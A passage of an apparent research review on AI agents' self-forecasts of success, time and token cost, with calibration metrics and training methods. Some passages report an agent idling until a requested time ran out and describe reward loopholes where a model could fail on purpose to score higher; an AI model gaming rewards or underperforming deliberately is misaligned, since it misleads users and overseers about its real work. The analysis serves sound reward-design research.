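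Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken, first with time cues in the records and then with the cues removed. Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the cues and 5.38 without them. Fable's and Astra's typical errors both rose to a factor of about 2.6, which was 1.9 times Fable's earlier error and 2.5 times Astra's. When the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, their answers were almost exact.

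Removing the cues also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, so the agents lost other evidence of how much work they had done. This probably matters most for exam questions, where reasoning takes up most of the run. Without those questions, typical estimates were off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. An agent can still infer something about run time from the number of steps in the record. In a preliminary study, the correlation between the number of visible events and run time was 0.91 for agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and 0.52 for agents in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

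The agents made these estimates after the work, so this doesn't measure forecasting. The estimates suggest that agents infer elapsed time from the record of their work instead of sensing it, and an agent has no such record before it starts.

### Working for a requested time

An agent that is bad at forecasting how long it will take can still be good at working for as long as a user asks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by telling agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. They ran each task at three requested durations, the longest usually 16 times the shortest.

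| Agent | Typical miss when forecasting | Typical miss when asked to work for a set time | Runs within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6× | 2.9× | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8× | 1.8× | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9× | 1.2× | 63% |

Fable was the best of the three at forecasting and the worst at keeping to a requested time. An agent can keep to a requested time without a forecast by checking the clock and deciding whether to continue. When asked to work 16 times as long, Astra ran about 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work where it could always improve the result.

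One run shows why access to a clock isn't enough. Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked a clock, explaining that it did so to keep to the requested 75 seconds. It gave its answer after 15 minutes, having counted the time only from that first check.

An agent can also finish on time without working for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that required tools. In 11, Astra was still making progress or waiting for a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. These 14 were 9% of the 158 Astra runs that they could classify.

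In a test of forecasting, an agent that knows its forecast and can read a clock could make the forecast come true by waiting. *AgentTime* prevents this by holding the forecast and the work in separate sessions. Rewarding an agent for matching a forecast it can remember might teach it to wait.

### Forecasts of token use

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast how many tokens they would use on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models could explore the code and run existing tests before forecasting, but they couldn't start the fix. The prompt included a worked example of a forecast. The researchers compared the forecasts with the number of tokens the same models used when they attempted the tasks.

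The forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of the tokens it would write (output tokens). Correlations were usually lower for the tokens a model would read (input tokens), though Kimi K2's reached 0.38. Every model tended to forecast too few tokens, especially input tokens.

The worked example didn't cause the low forecasts. Without it, most models didn't reliably give a forecast, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did, and their forecasts were even lower. Their forecasts also correlated less with actual use, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.21.

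Forecasting also used tokens. GPT-5.2's forecasts used less than 6% as many tokens as the tasks themselves, and Sonnet 4.5's used 32% as many. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 did not produce the best forecasts, yet they used more than twice as many tokens on forecasting as on the tasks, so attempting the task and counting the tokens would have used fewer tokens than forecasting.

Some of the error is unavoidable because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Across four runs of a task, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Experts' ratings of how long a developer would need don't help much, since their rank correlation with token use was only 0.32.

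### Why input tokens are hard to forecast

An agent calls the model many times, and each call normally includes everything that has happened so far. The model therefore reads the same text again and again. If the first call contains $L$ tokens, each step adds $g$ tokens, and there are $K$ calls, the total input is

$$KL + g\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

With $L$ = 5,000 and $g$ = 2,000, an agent reads 480,000 input tokens over 20 calls and 1,760,000 over 40, which is 3.7 times as many. If it expects to make 20 calls but needs 40, it will underestimate its input tokens by about 73%.

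The token total also depends on when each step happens. A 3,000-token file adds 90,000 tokens if an agent opens it with 30 calls left, but only 3,000 with one left.

Even a correct forecast of total tokens doesn't determine the price. Companies charge less for input that the model has recently processed and their systems have stored, or cached. When Bai and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so an output token cost 80 times as much as a cached one. To forecast the price, an agent would have to forecast each kind of token separately.

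### Whether a task fits within a budget

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can forecast how much of a budget they still need. They recorded an agent's complete run, then showed the same model the record up to each turn. At each point, they asked the model to estimate a range for how much more it would need, or to say that the task was impossible within the budget.

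The study covered five models and four settings. The budget was measured in tokens for a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching for information, and software issues from SWE-bench. In a simulated warehouse, the agent had to manage money, weeks and storage space.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, ranges that missed the true remaining cost were more often too low than too high. In a pilot where five models forecast a single total at the start, all of them also underestimated more often than they overestimated.

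Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at predicting whether a task was feasible. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between the two across the 20 combinations. But the warehouse has no separate success rate, so only 15 combinations can be compared, and with so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The paper's introduction also gives the same figure for a different measure, how often a model's range contains the true cost. The evidence that the link is weak is therefore limited, although individual results fit it. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

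The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their ratings changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping when the model rated the task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

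Models seem to learn to predict whether a task is feasible more easily than how much it will require. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle raised its accuracy on feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, the ranges it predicted for the amount still needed contained the true value only 47% of the time.

### Predicting cost from past runs

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to forecast token use instead of asking the agent. They trained it on records of earlier runs and tested it on new tasks. The full data set has 11,712 runs by six models on four benchmarks.

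Before a task began, the program's average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best competing method, which could be a different method for each combination of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the program missed by an average of 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts. Once the agent had completed some calls, the program's average error was 27.8% smaller than that of the best competitor. Much of the information about token use therefore seems to become available only during the task.

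Ouyang and colleagues also compared ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. Before the task began, the agent's ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the program's, which were about twice as wide. A user setting a spending limit would be better served by a wide range that usually contains the true cost than by a narrow one that misses it nearly half the time.

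The program also runs quickly, taking a total of 33 milliseconds per run to update the forecast after every call. Its main drawback is that it needs past runs to learn from. On an unfamiliar kind of task, it did worse than the agent's own forecasts until it had 20 examples.

### Why time is too high and tokens too low

Underestimating tokens would by itself tend to make an agent underestimate time, but the agent can overestimate time if it also underestimates its own speed. For example, ignoring time spent on tools, an agent that forecasts half the actual tokens and twice the actual time is implicitly assuming a quarter of its true speed.

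The most likely reason for the long time forecasts is that models learn about durations from text about people. This would explain why GPT-5 forecast minutes for replies that took seconds. But newer models don't simply repeat human times. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. Fable forecast that rebuilding the program LuaJIT would take 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, or about two years of full-time work.

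The models predicted almost no speed advantage over people on short tasks and roughly a tenfold advantage on long ones. One conjecture is that they start from a human duration and reduce it too little, especially for short tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents could also learn how long tools take from timestamps in their training data, or assume a writing speed for themselves. Their experiments can't separate these explanations.

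Token forecasts have no obvious human equivalent for models to draw on. A model may count the text it expects to read and write only once, even though it will reread most of it. This would explain why forecasts are worse for input tokens than for output tokens, but not why models also underestimate output tokens, which the harness doesn't count repeatedly in the same way.

Optimism could explain both, since an agent that expects its first fix to work won't allow for failed tests and second attempts. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved, about two million more in Kimi K2's case. An agent that is overconfident about success could therefore underestimate how many tokens it will use, though none of these studies tested that link.

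The studies also used different models and tasks, which may partly explain the contrast between time and tokens. A direct test would ask one agent to forecast the number of calls, the tokens it will read and write, its speed and its run time for the same task. If the agent forecast too few calls, a likely cause would be optimism about the work. If it forecast the calls correctly but too few input tokens, it would be overlooking how often it rereads its context. If it forecast the tokens correctly but too long a run time, it would be misjudging its own speed or its tools.

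## Whether larger models and reasoning models forecast better

A stronger model can look better calibrated than a weaker one without being any better at predicting which tasks it will solve. For example, if a model forecasts 80% for every task and its success rate rises from 30% to 80%, its overconfidence and its ECE both fall from 50 percentage points to zero.

The Brier score has the same weakness. For a constant forecast $f$ and a success rate $s$, it is

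$$\text{Brier} = (f - s)^2 + s(1 - s),$$

so it falls from 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 at a success rate of 30% to 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 at 80%. The AUROC stays at 0.5.

### A trained model that says 80% every time

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models to state their confidence. They trained one 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems to state its chance of success before it started thinking, then tested it on new maths problems and three other sets of questions.

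| Test | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.269 | 0.495 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.273 | 0.571 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.487 |

A constant forecast of 80.5% would reproduce every ECE and Brier score in the table to within about 0.001. The model must therefore have forecast about 80% almost every time, even on questions it nearly always got wrong. These forecasts gave it an excellent ECE on the maths problems.

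A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way had an ECE of 0.070 and an AUROC of 0.681 on the maths problems. Judged by ECE, the larger model forecasts better. Judged by AUROC, it can hardly tell the problems apart, while the smaller one can. (The two models also have different architectures, so size may not be the cause.)

### What a fair comparison needs

One remedy is to choose tasks so that every model has the same success rate. In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving the next one. A model that consistently predicts an 80% chance of success is then overconfident by 30 percentage points, regardless of how capable it is.

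AUROC depends partly on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so equal success rates don't make two AUROCs comparable. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 10% chance in the other half. If it forecasts these chances exactly, its AUROC is 0.90. If the chances are 60% and 40% instead, exact forecasts give an AUROC of only 0.60, although the success rate is 50% in both tests. A stronger model given harder tasks could therefore get a lower AUROC just because those tasks are more alike in difficulty.

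Using the same tasks for every model avoids this problem, but stronger models may fail too few of them to give a reliable AUROC. If a model solves 95 of 100 tasks, its AUROC depends on five failures, some of which may be grading errors. A good comparison would therefore report both discrimination and calibration, give the number of failures, and check whether the result holds on easier and harder tasks.

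### Size and general capability

The evidence that larger or more capable models forecast better is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved with size, but they trained their models to forecast, so the larger ones may have learned forecasting better from that training. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for their percentage chance of solving short Python problems, only the Claude models seemed to improve with capability. On long software tasks, the models that solved more issues typically didn't discriminate better.

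Comparing models' forecasts of how much of a budget they will need can also mislead. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models were more optimistic in these forecasts, but weaker models can also use more of the budget. On the software issues, Qwen3 235B took 63 turns on average and Claude Opus 4.7 took 12. If both had expected to take 12, only Qwen would have looked optimistic.

### Confidence after reasoning

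*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reasoning improves confidence estimates. The study compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence in it, and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Because the models gave these ratings after reasoning through the question, the ratings weren't forecasts made in advance.

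The reasoning models did better on all the calibration measures, including AUROC, in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results in the published tables, which is probably a copying error. With both left out, the reasoning models still did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. Because of the duplication, the paper's only comparison of one model with thinking on and off, which used Qwen3, is unreliable.

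The table shows the other results on two sets of factual questions, except those for a second reasoning model based on Qwen2.5. Each cell lists the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

| Models | Questions | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| | NonambigQA | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
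| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| | NonambigQA | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |
| | NonambigQA | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.721, 0.743 |

Yoon and colleagues chose these questions because reasoning does little to help models answer them. The success rates are close, and the reasoning model has the lower rate in four of the six rows, so a higher success rate can't explain the better calibration. Discrimination improved only slightly, except for GLM. R1-Distill's ECE on trivia fell by two thirds while its AUROC rose by only 0.013, so it improved mostly in its overall level of confidence.

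To find out where the benefit comes from, the researchers removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence again. With no reasoning, its AUROC on trivia fell from 0.782 to 0.689 and its ECE rose to 0.150, both worse than the ordinary Qwen model's. So training it as a reasoning model hadn't made it better at judging its ability before it started to reason. Removing the passages in which it explored alternatives or changed its mind also made both scores much worse (an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.734). Removing only the part where it considered its confidence made little difference.

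Ordinary models also benefited from reasoning in this way. When the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning, GLM-4's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue after they had finished didn't reliably help further. Reasoning models' advantage over ordinary models grew with model size, which is some evidence that larger models make better use of reasoning.

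### More reasoning on the same model

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions and found them typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower on the sets where a model answered more questions correctly. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between success rate and ECE was −1. An overconfident model that always stated the same confidence would produce the same correlation, because its ECE would be that confidence minus its success rate.

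They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, the ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than their stated confidence, which itself rose by about 5 points (10.8 minus 5.5). On SimpleQA, where accuracy barely improved, the ECE rose.

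The models answered some questions wrongly at every level of effort. On these, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 points and Claude's by 2. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so both models' confidence in wrong answers rose as they reasoned more. Discrimination could still have improved if confidence in correct answers rose even more, but Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this.

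*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence. The models judged how confident experts were in claims about climate and health. Letting the models search for evidence helped far more than letting them think for longer. These results are weak evidence about forecasts of success, because a model can misjudge experts' confidence and still predict its own success accurately.

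### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which replies people prefer. For reasoning models, the reward often depends on whether a program verifies that the answer is correct.

Such rewards can spoil calibration. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model trained to predict text minimises the loss

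$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to A. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, so the model's probability matches the true frequency. If the model instead earns one point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy is to answer A every time. The model's token probabilities then suggest certainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

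Mei and colleagues say this is why earlier research found that token probabilities were poorly calibrated after training on human feedback. They report that GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.7 on exam questions before that training, lower than that of any reasoning model they tested. The figure must be a percentage, since 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 would mean very poor calibration.

The percentage a model states in words can become inaccurate if training rewards only the answer, because an accurate percentage earns nothing extra. Finlay and colleagues trained two reasoning models on maths problems, rewarding correct answers but not calibration, and measured what happened.

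| Model | Success rate before, after | ECE before, after | AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 76.1%, 78.9% | 0.208, 0.211 | 0.644, 0.502 |
| 30 billion parameters | 75.1%, 83.3% | 0.137, 0.162 | 0.609, 0.528 |

After training, both models were better at maths but had lost nearly all their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, so it did not reflect this loss. Both models' ECE after training almost equalled their failure rate, which means they were stating close to 100% confidence nearly every time.

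This seems to contradict Yoon's results, since reasoning models often receive this kind of training. The thinking and the reward may have opposite effects. Exploring alternatives gives a model evidence about its answer, while a reward based only on correctness doesn't train it to report that evidence. Finlay's training also covered only problems with numerical answers, so the effect may be weaker in commercial models.

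*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 records of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to think made them correct themselves and express doubt more often. But their doubt was often unrelated to whether the answer was right, and when it was related, it tended to accompany wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues found something similar when they removed phrases such as "maybe" from R1-Distill's reasoning, which worsened its ECE on trivia but raised its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. Expressing doubt may therefore lower a model's confidence overall without helping it much to identify its wrong answers.

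### Declining to answer in system cards

When companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Recent cards contain some evidence about whether models decline questions they can't answer. Declining is related to forecasting, but a reasoning model may have tried to answer the question before declining.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic grades answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Like ECE, this score can improve because a model knows more answers, even if it is no better at recognizing which ones it doesn't know. A model that never declines to answer scores −20 points if it knows 40% of the answers and +60 if it knows 80%.

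Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score (correct minus incorrect answers) was slightly lower. If its knowledge was otherwise unchanged, slightly fewer than half of the extra answers were correct. Answering raises the expected net score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so the extra answers were close to break-even. The model may have become more willing to answer without becoming worse at judging what it knows. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6, which could mean that Sonnet 5 knows more, declines more often, or is better at choosing when to decline.

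In tests by the company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had recorded at the time, according to the newsletter karozieminski. But 86% of its other responses were wrong answers rather than refusals to answer. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and declined only about 6%.

### The evidence side by side

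The table includes results from earlier sections. "During" means that the model gave its estimates while working.

| Study | What was compared | When the model gave the estimate | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Larger and smaller models, trained to forecast | Before | Smallest models worst on trivia | Generally better with size |
| Barkan and colleagues, short Python problems | More and less capable models | Before | Better for Claude, no trend for Llama or GPT | Apparently better for Claude, no trend for Llama or GPT |
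| Barkan and colleagues, long software tasks | Reasoning and ordinary models | After one step, then during | Similar or worse with reasoning | Similar or worse with reasoning |
| Lin and colleagues | Models with higher and lower success rates | During | Ranges for cost only weakly related to success | Predictions of feasibility only weakly related to success |
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary models | After | Better with reasoning | Mostly better with reasoning |
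| Mei and colleagues | More and less reasoning | After | Better where accuracy rose, worse on SimpleQA | Not reported |
| Finlay and colleagues | Before and after training on correctness alone | After | Slightly worse | Fell almost to chance |

The results that favour reasoning models come from measuring models' confidence in answers they had already given. Only one comparison of reasoning and ordinary models in the table comes close to testing forecasts made before the attempt. It used long software tasks and found no benefit from reasoning. Barkan and colleagues had expected a benefit because they thought training models to reason would encourage them to correct course.

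### Whether reasoning could improve a forecast

Thinking about a task before forecasting could help a model notice what it doesn't know, as the forecasting agent did in the qutebrowser example from Kaddour and colleagues. Yoon's results also suggest that exploring alternatives gives a model useful information, though in that work the model used it to judge an answer it had already produced.

But thinking can also produce a plausible plan, which a model may wrongly take as a sign that it will succeed. The estimate for the qutebrowser task rose to 82% once an agent could see the patch, even though the patch failed. The models that Mei and colleagues tested also grew more confident in wrong answers as they reasoned for longer. Having a model look for flaws in its reasoning doesn't always correct this overconfidence. In the same study, when a fresh copy of each model criticised the earlier reasoning,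 DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

On a short task, a model that thinks for long enough has in effect made the attempt, and if it then has to start again, the second attempt may go differently. In the earlier test, a model has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. If it rehearses each task once, knows for certain whether it succeeded, and forecasts the same result for a separate attempt, its AUROC is 0.82. If it doesn't rehearse but knows which tasks are easy, its AUROC is 0.90. The rehearsal forecast does worse because the model sometimes fails an easy task or solves a hard one, so a single result is a noisy measure of difficulty.

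Few published studies seem to compare models' advance forecasts with reasoning on and off, and evidence on the models of late 2026 is thin. The studies of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra described earlier measured forecasts of how long tasks would take or reports on finished work, and the system cards report how often models decline to answer. None of these shows how well the newest models predict which tasks they will solve.

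A direct test would use one model, keep the conditions of the attempt fixed with reasoning on, and vary only how much the model can reason before forecasting, from none to as much as it uses in the attempt. If a small allowance raised the AUROC, brief reasoning would be enough to improve the forecast. If the AUROC rose only when the model used about as many tokens as an attempt, the model would probably be solving the task before forecasting, and asking for a forecast would save the user no time or compute.

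## Correcting and training forecasts

An overconfident model's forecasts can still be useful if the user knows how far to discount them. Comparing past forecasts with their results is the least resource-intensive way to work this out. Showing the model its own record requires a longer prompt. Training the model takes the most resources, but it is more likely to improve how well the model ranks tasks by likelihood of success, as well as the overall level of its forecasts.

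### Recalibrating from past results

Platt scaling corrects a forecast with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. One common version is

$$f' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{f}{1-f} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $f$ is the model's forecast and $f'$ is the corrected one. The logarithm converts the forecast to log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. (A forecast of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so it has to be capped at something like 99% first.) The values of $a$ and $b$ are the ones that give the past results the highest probability.

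Suppose an agent has attempted 200 tasks. It forecast 90% on 100 of them and solved 40, and it forecast 60% on the other 100 and solved 20. The best fit is $a$ = 0.55 and $b$ = −1.61, which gives these corrections:

| Forecast | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected forecast | 17% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 71% |

A user who wants to start only tasks with a better than even chance of success should therefore require a forecast above 95%. As with the simple subtraction described earlier, AUROC stays the same, as long as $a$ is positive.

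Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in finished patches. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far lower than with the bug-finding prompt, but the corrected estimates were still poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Most of the estimates were probably close to the overall success rate of 35%.

An ECE of 0.01 is also suspiciously good. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically put the success rate about 4 percentage points away from even a perfect forecast of 35%. This gap disappears when a correction is tested on the tasks used to fit it, because fitting makes the average forecast equal the success rate on those tasks. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted and tested their correction on different tasks.

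The correction stops working when the relationship between forecasts and results changes. In the example above, suppose a new version of the agent solves 60% of the tasks that it forecasts at 80%. Its own forecast is 20 points too high, but the corrected forecast of 30% is 30 points too low, so the old correction increases the error. A change in the kind of task can also make the correction inaccurate.

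The record can be misleading in other ways. If the grader rejected correct solutions, the corrected forecasts predict the grader's verdict, which may not be what the user cares about. If the agent attempts only tasks with high forecasts, the record contains no evidence about whether low forecasts are accurate. Attempting a few tasks with low forecasts would show whether the agent has started to underestimate itself.

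### Showing the model its record

A model can also try to correct its forecasts if its prompt contains feedback on earlier ones. *Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) adapts a game that people use to practise stating their confidence. *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* describes the original, created in 2012 for the Center for Applied Rationality.

In the adapted game, a model answers questions with two options and states a confidence from 50% to 99%. After each question, the researchers tell it the correct answer, its score, and whether it has been overconfident or underconfident so far. They then put a summary of the game in the prompt and test the model on other questions.

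They tried two scoring rules, which differ only in the penalty for wrong answers. The last two columns of the table, calculated for this report, give the average score for a model whose true chance of being right is 70%.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong, symmetric | Points if wrong, exponential | Average, symmetric | Average, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
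| 60% | 26 | −26 | −32 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| 70% | 49 | −49 | −74 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| 80% | 68 | −68 | −132 | 27.2 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 85 | −85 | −232 | 34.0 | −10.1 |
| 99% | 99 | −99 | −564 | 39.6 | −99.9 |

Under the exponential rule, the model does best by stating its true chance. Under the symmetric rule, it does best by always claiming 99%.

Fang and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on exam questions and trivia. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5 to 13 percentage points in all 16 comparisons. The symmetric scoring rule rewards exaggeration, yet it worked nearly as well as the exponential one, so the models probably weren't working out how to maximise their scores. The improvement more likely came from telling the models plainly that they had been overconfident.

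The models remained badly calibrated on the harder questions. On the exam questions, Llama 70B's ECE fell only from 0.60 to 0.53 or 0.54. The game may have been too easy to reveal how overconfident the models were. In a sample game, Llama 8B got four of five questions right with an average confidence of 86%, so the feedback showed only 6 points of overconfidence. On the exam questions, which have ten options, its ECE was 0.62. Feedback from tasks similar to those the model will face would probably help more.

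The effect on ranking was mixed. AUROC rose in 12 comparisons, by up to 7 points, and fell in four, by up to 6. The models' accuracy on the questions also fell in 12 comparisons, by up to 4 points.

A later version of Fang and colleagues' paper, retitled *REHEARSE*, combines the game with chain-of-thought reasoning and reports much larger gains. Average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.13, but the average success rate also rose from 64% to 77%. On maths word problems, Llama 8B's success rate rose from 13% to 82%, which would have removed most of its overconfidence even if its stated confidence hadn't changed. For o3-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, which already reason before answering, ECE changed by at most about 0.03, and AUROC fell in five of six cases.

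In all these tests, the models stated their confidence along with their answers. Researchers could also give a model the same feedback before it forecasts its success on a task it hasn't yet attempted. The next section describes an experiment in which models learn from the outcomes of contracts.

### Why a Brier reward favours honest forecasts

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate forecasts. If $c$ is the confidence it states and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a reward based on the Brier score is

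$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 .$$

The expected Brier score is lowest for an honest forecast, as noted earlier, so the average reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of success $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 .$$

On average, for a task with a 30% chance of success, a forecast of 30% scores 0.79, a forecast of 80% scores 0.54, and a forecast of 0% scores 0.70.

This reward has a loophole if the same training also shapes the attempt. A model that fails on purpose and forecasts 0% earns the maximum of 1 every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for success:

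$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2 .$$

With an honest forecast, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right.

The logarithmic score doesn't work as a replacement here, although it also favours honest forecasts. Added to a point for success, it gives an honest model an average of

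$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with a forecast of 0% earns exactly 0, so the model would do better to fail on purpose on any question where its best answer has less than a 65% chance.

A common training step can also distort a good reward. Many methods sample a group of forecasts for one task, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) leaves out the division because dividing changes the scale of the reward from group to group.

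Suppose a task has a 30% chance of success and a group contains two forecasts, 20% and 40%. Both are off by 10 points, so they earn the same reward on average and training should favour neither. The lower forecast earns 0.12 more when the task fails, and the higher one earns 0.28 more when it succeeds. The division makes these margins equal. Because the lower forecast earns more 70% of the time, training then pushes the model's forecasts down, away from the true chance.

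### Results for single answers

Damani and colleagues used their combined reward to train versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained one version on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on maths problems. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. Each version reasoned, answered, assessed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence.

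The table compares these models with models rewarded only for correct answers. It also includes a classifier, a second model trained to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correct answers. "New kinds" are five or six other sets of questions.

| Training questions | Source of the confidence | ECE, same kind | AUROC, same kind | ECE, new kinds | AUROC, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
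| HotpotQA | Rewarded for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | Combined reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Rewarded for correctness only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | Combined reward | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The combined reward hardly changed the models' accuracy on the kinds of questions they were trained on (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA, and 72.7% against 72.9% on maths). Unlike Platt scaling, it also improved the models' ranking. The gain over simpler forecasts was still modest. On HotpotQA, the trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting 62%.

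Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model write an assessment of its uncertainty. When the trained model skipped the assessment, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write an assessment lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

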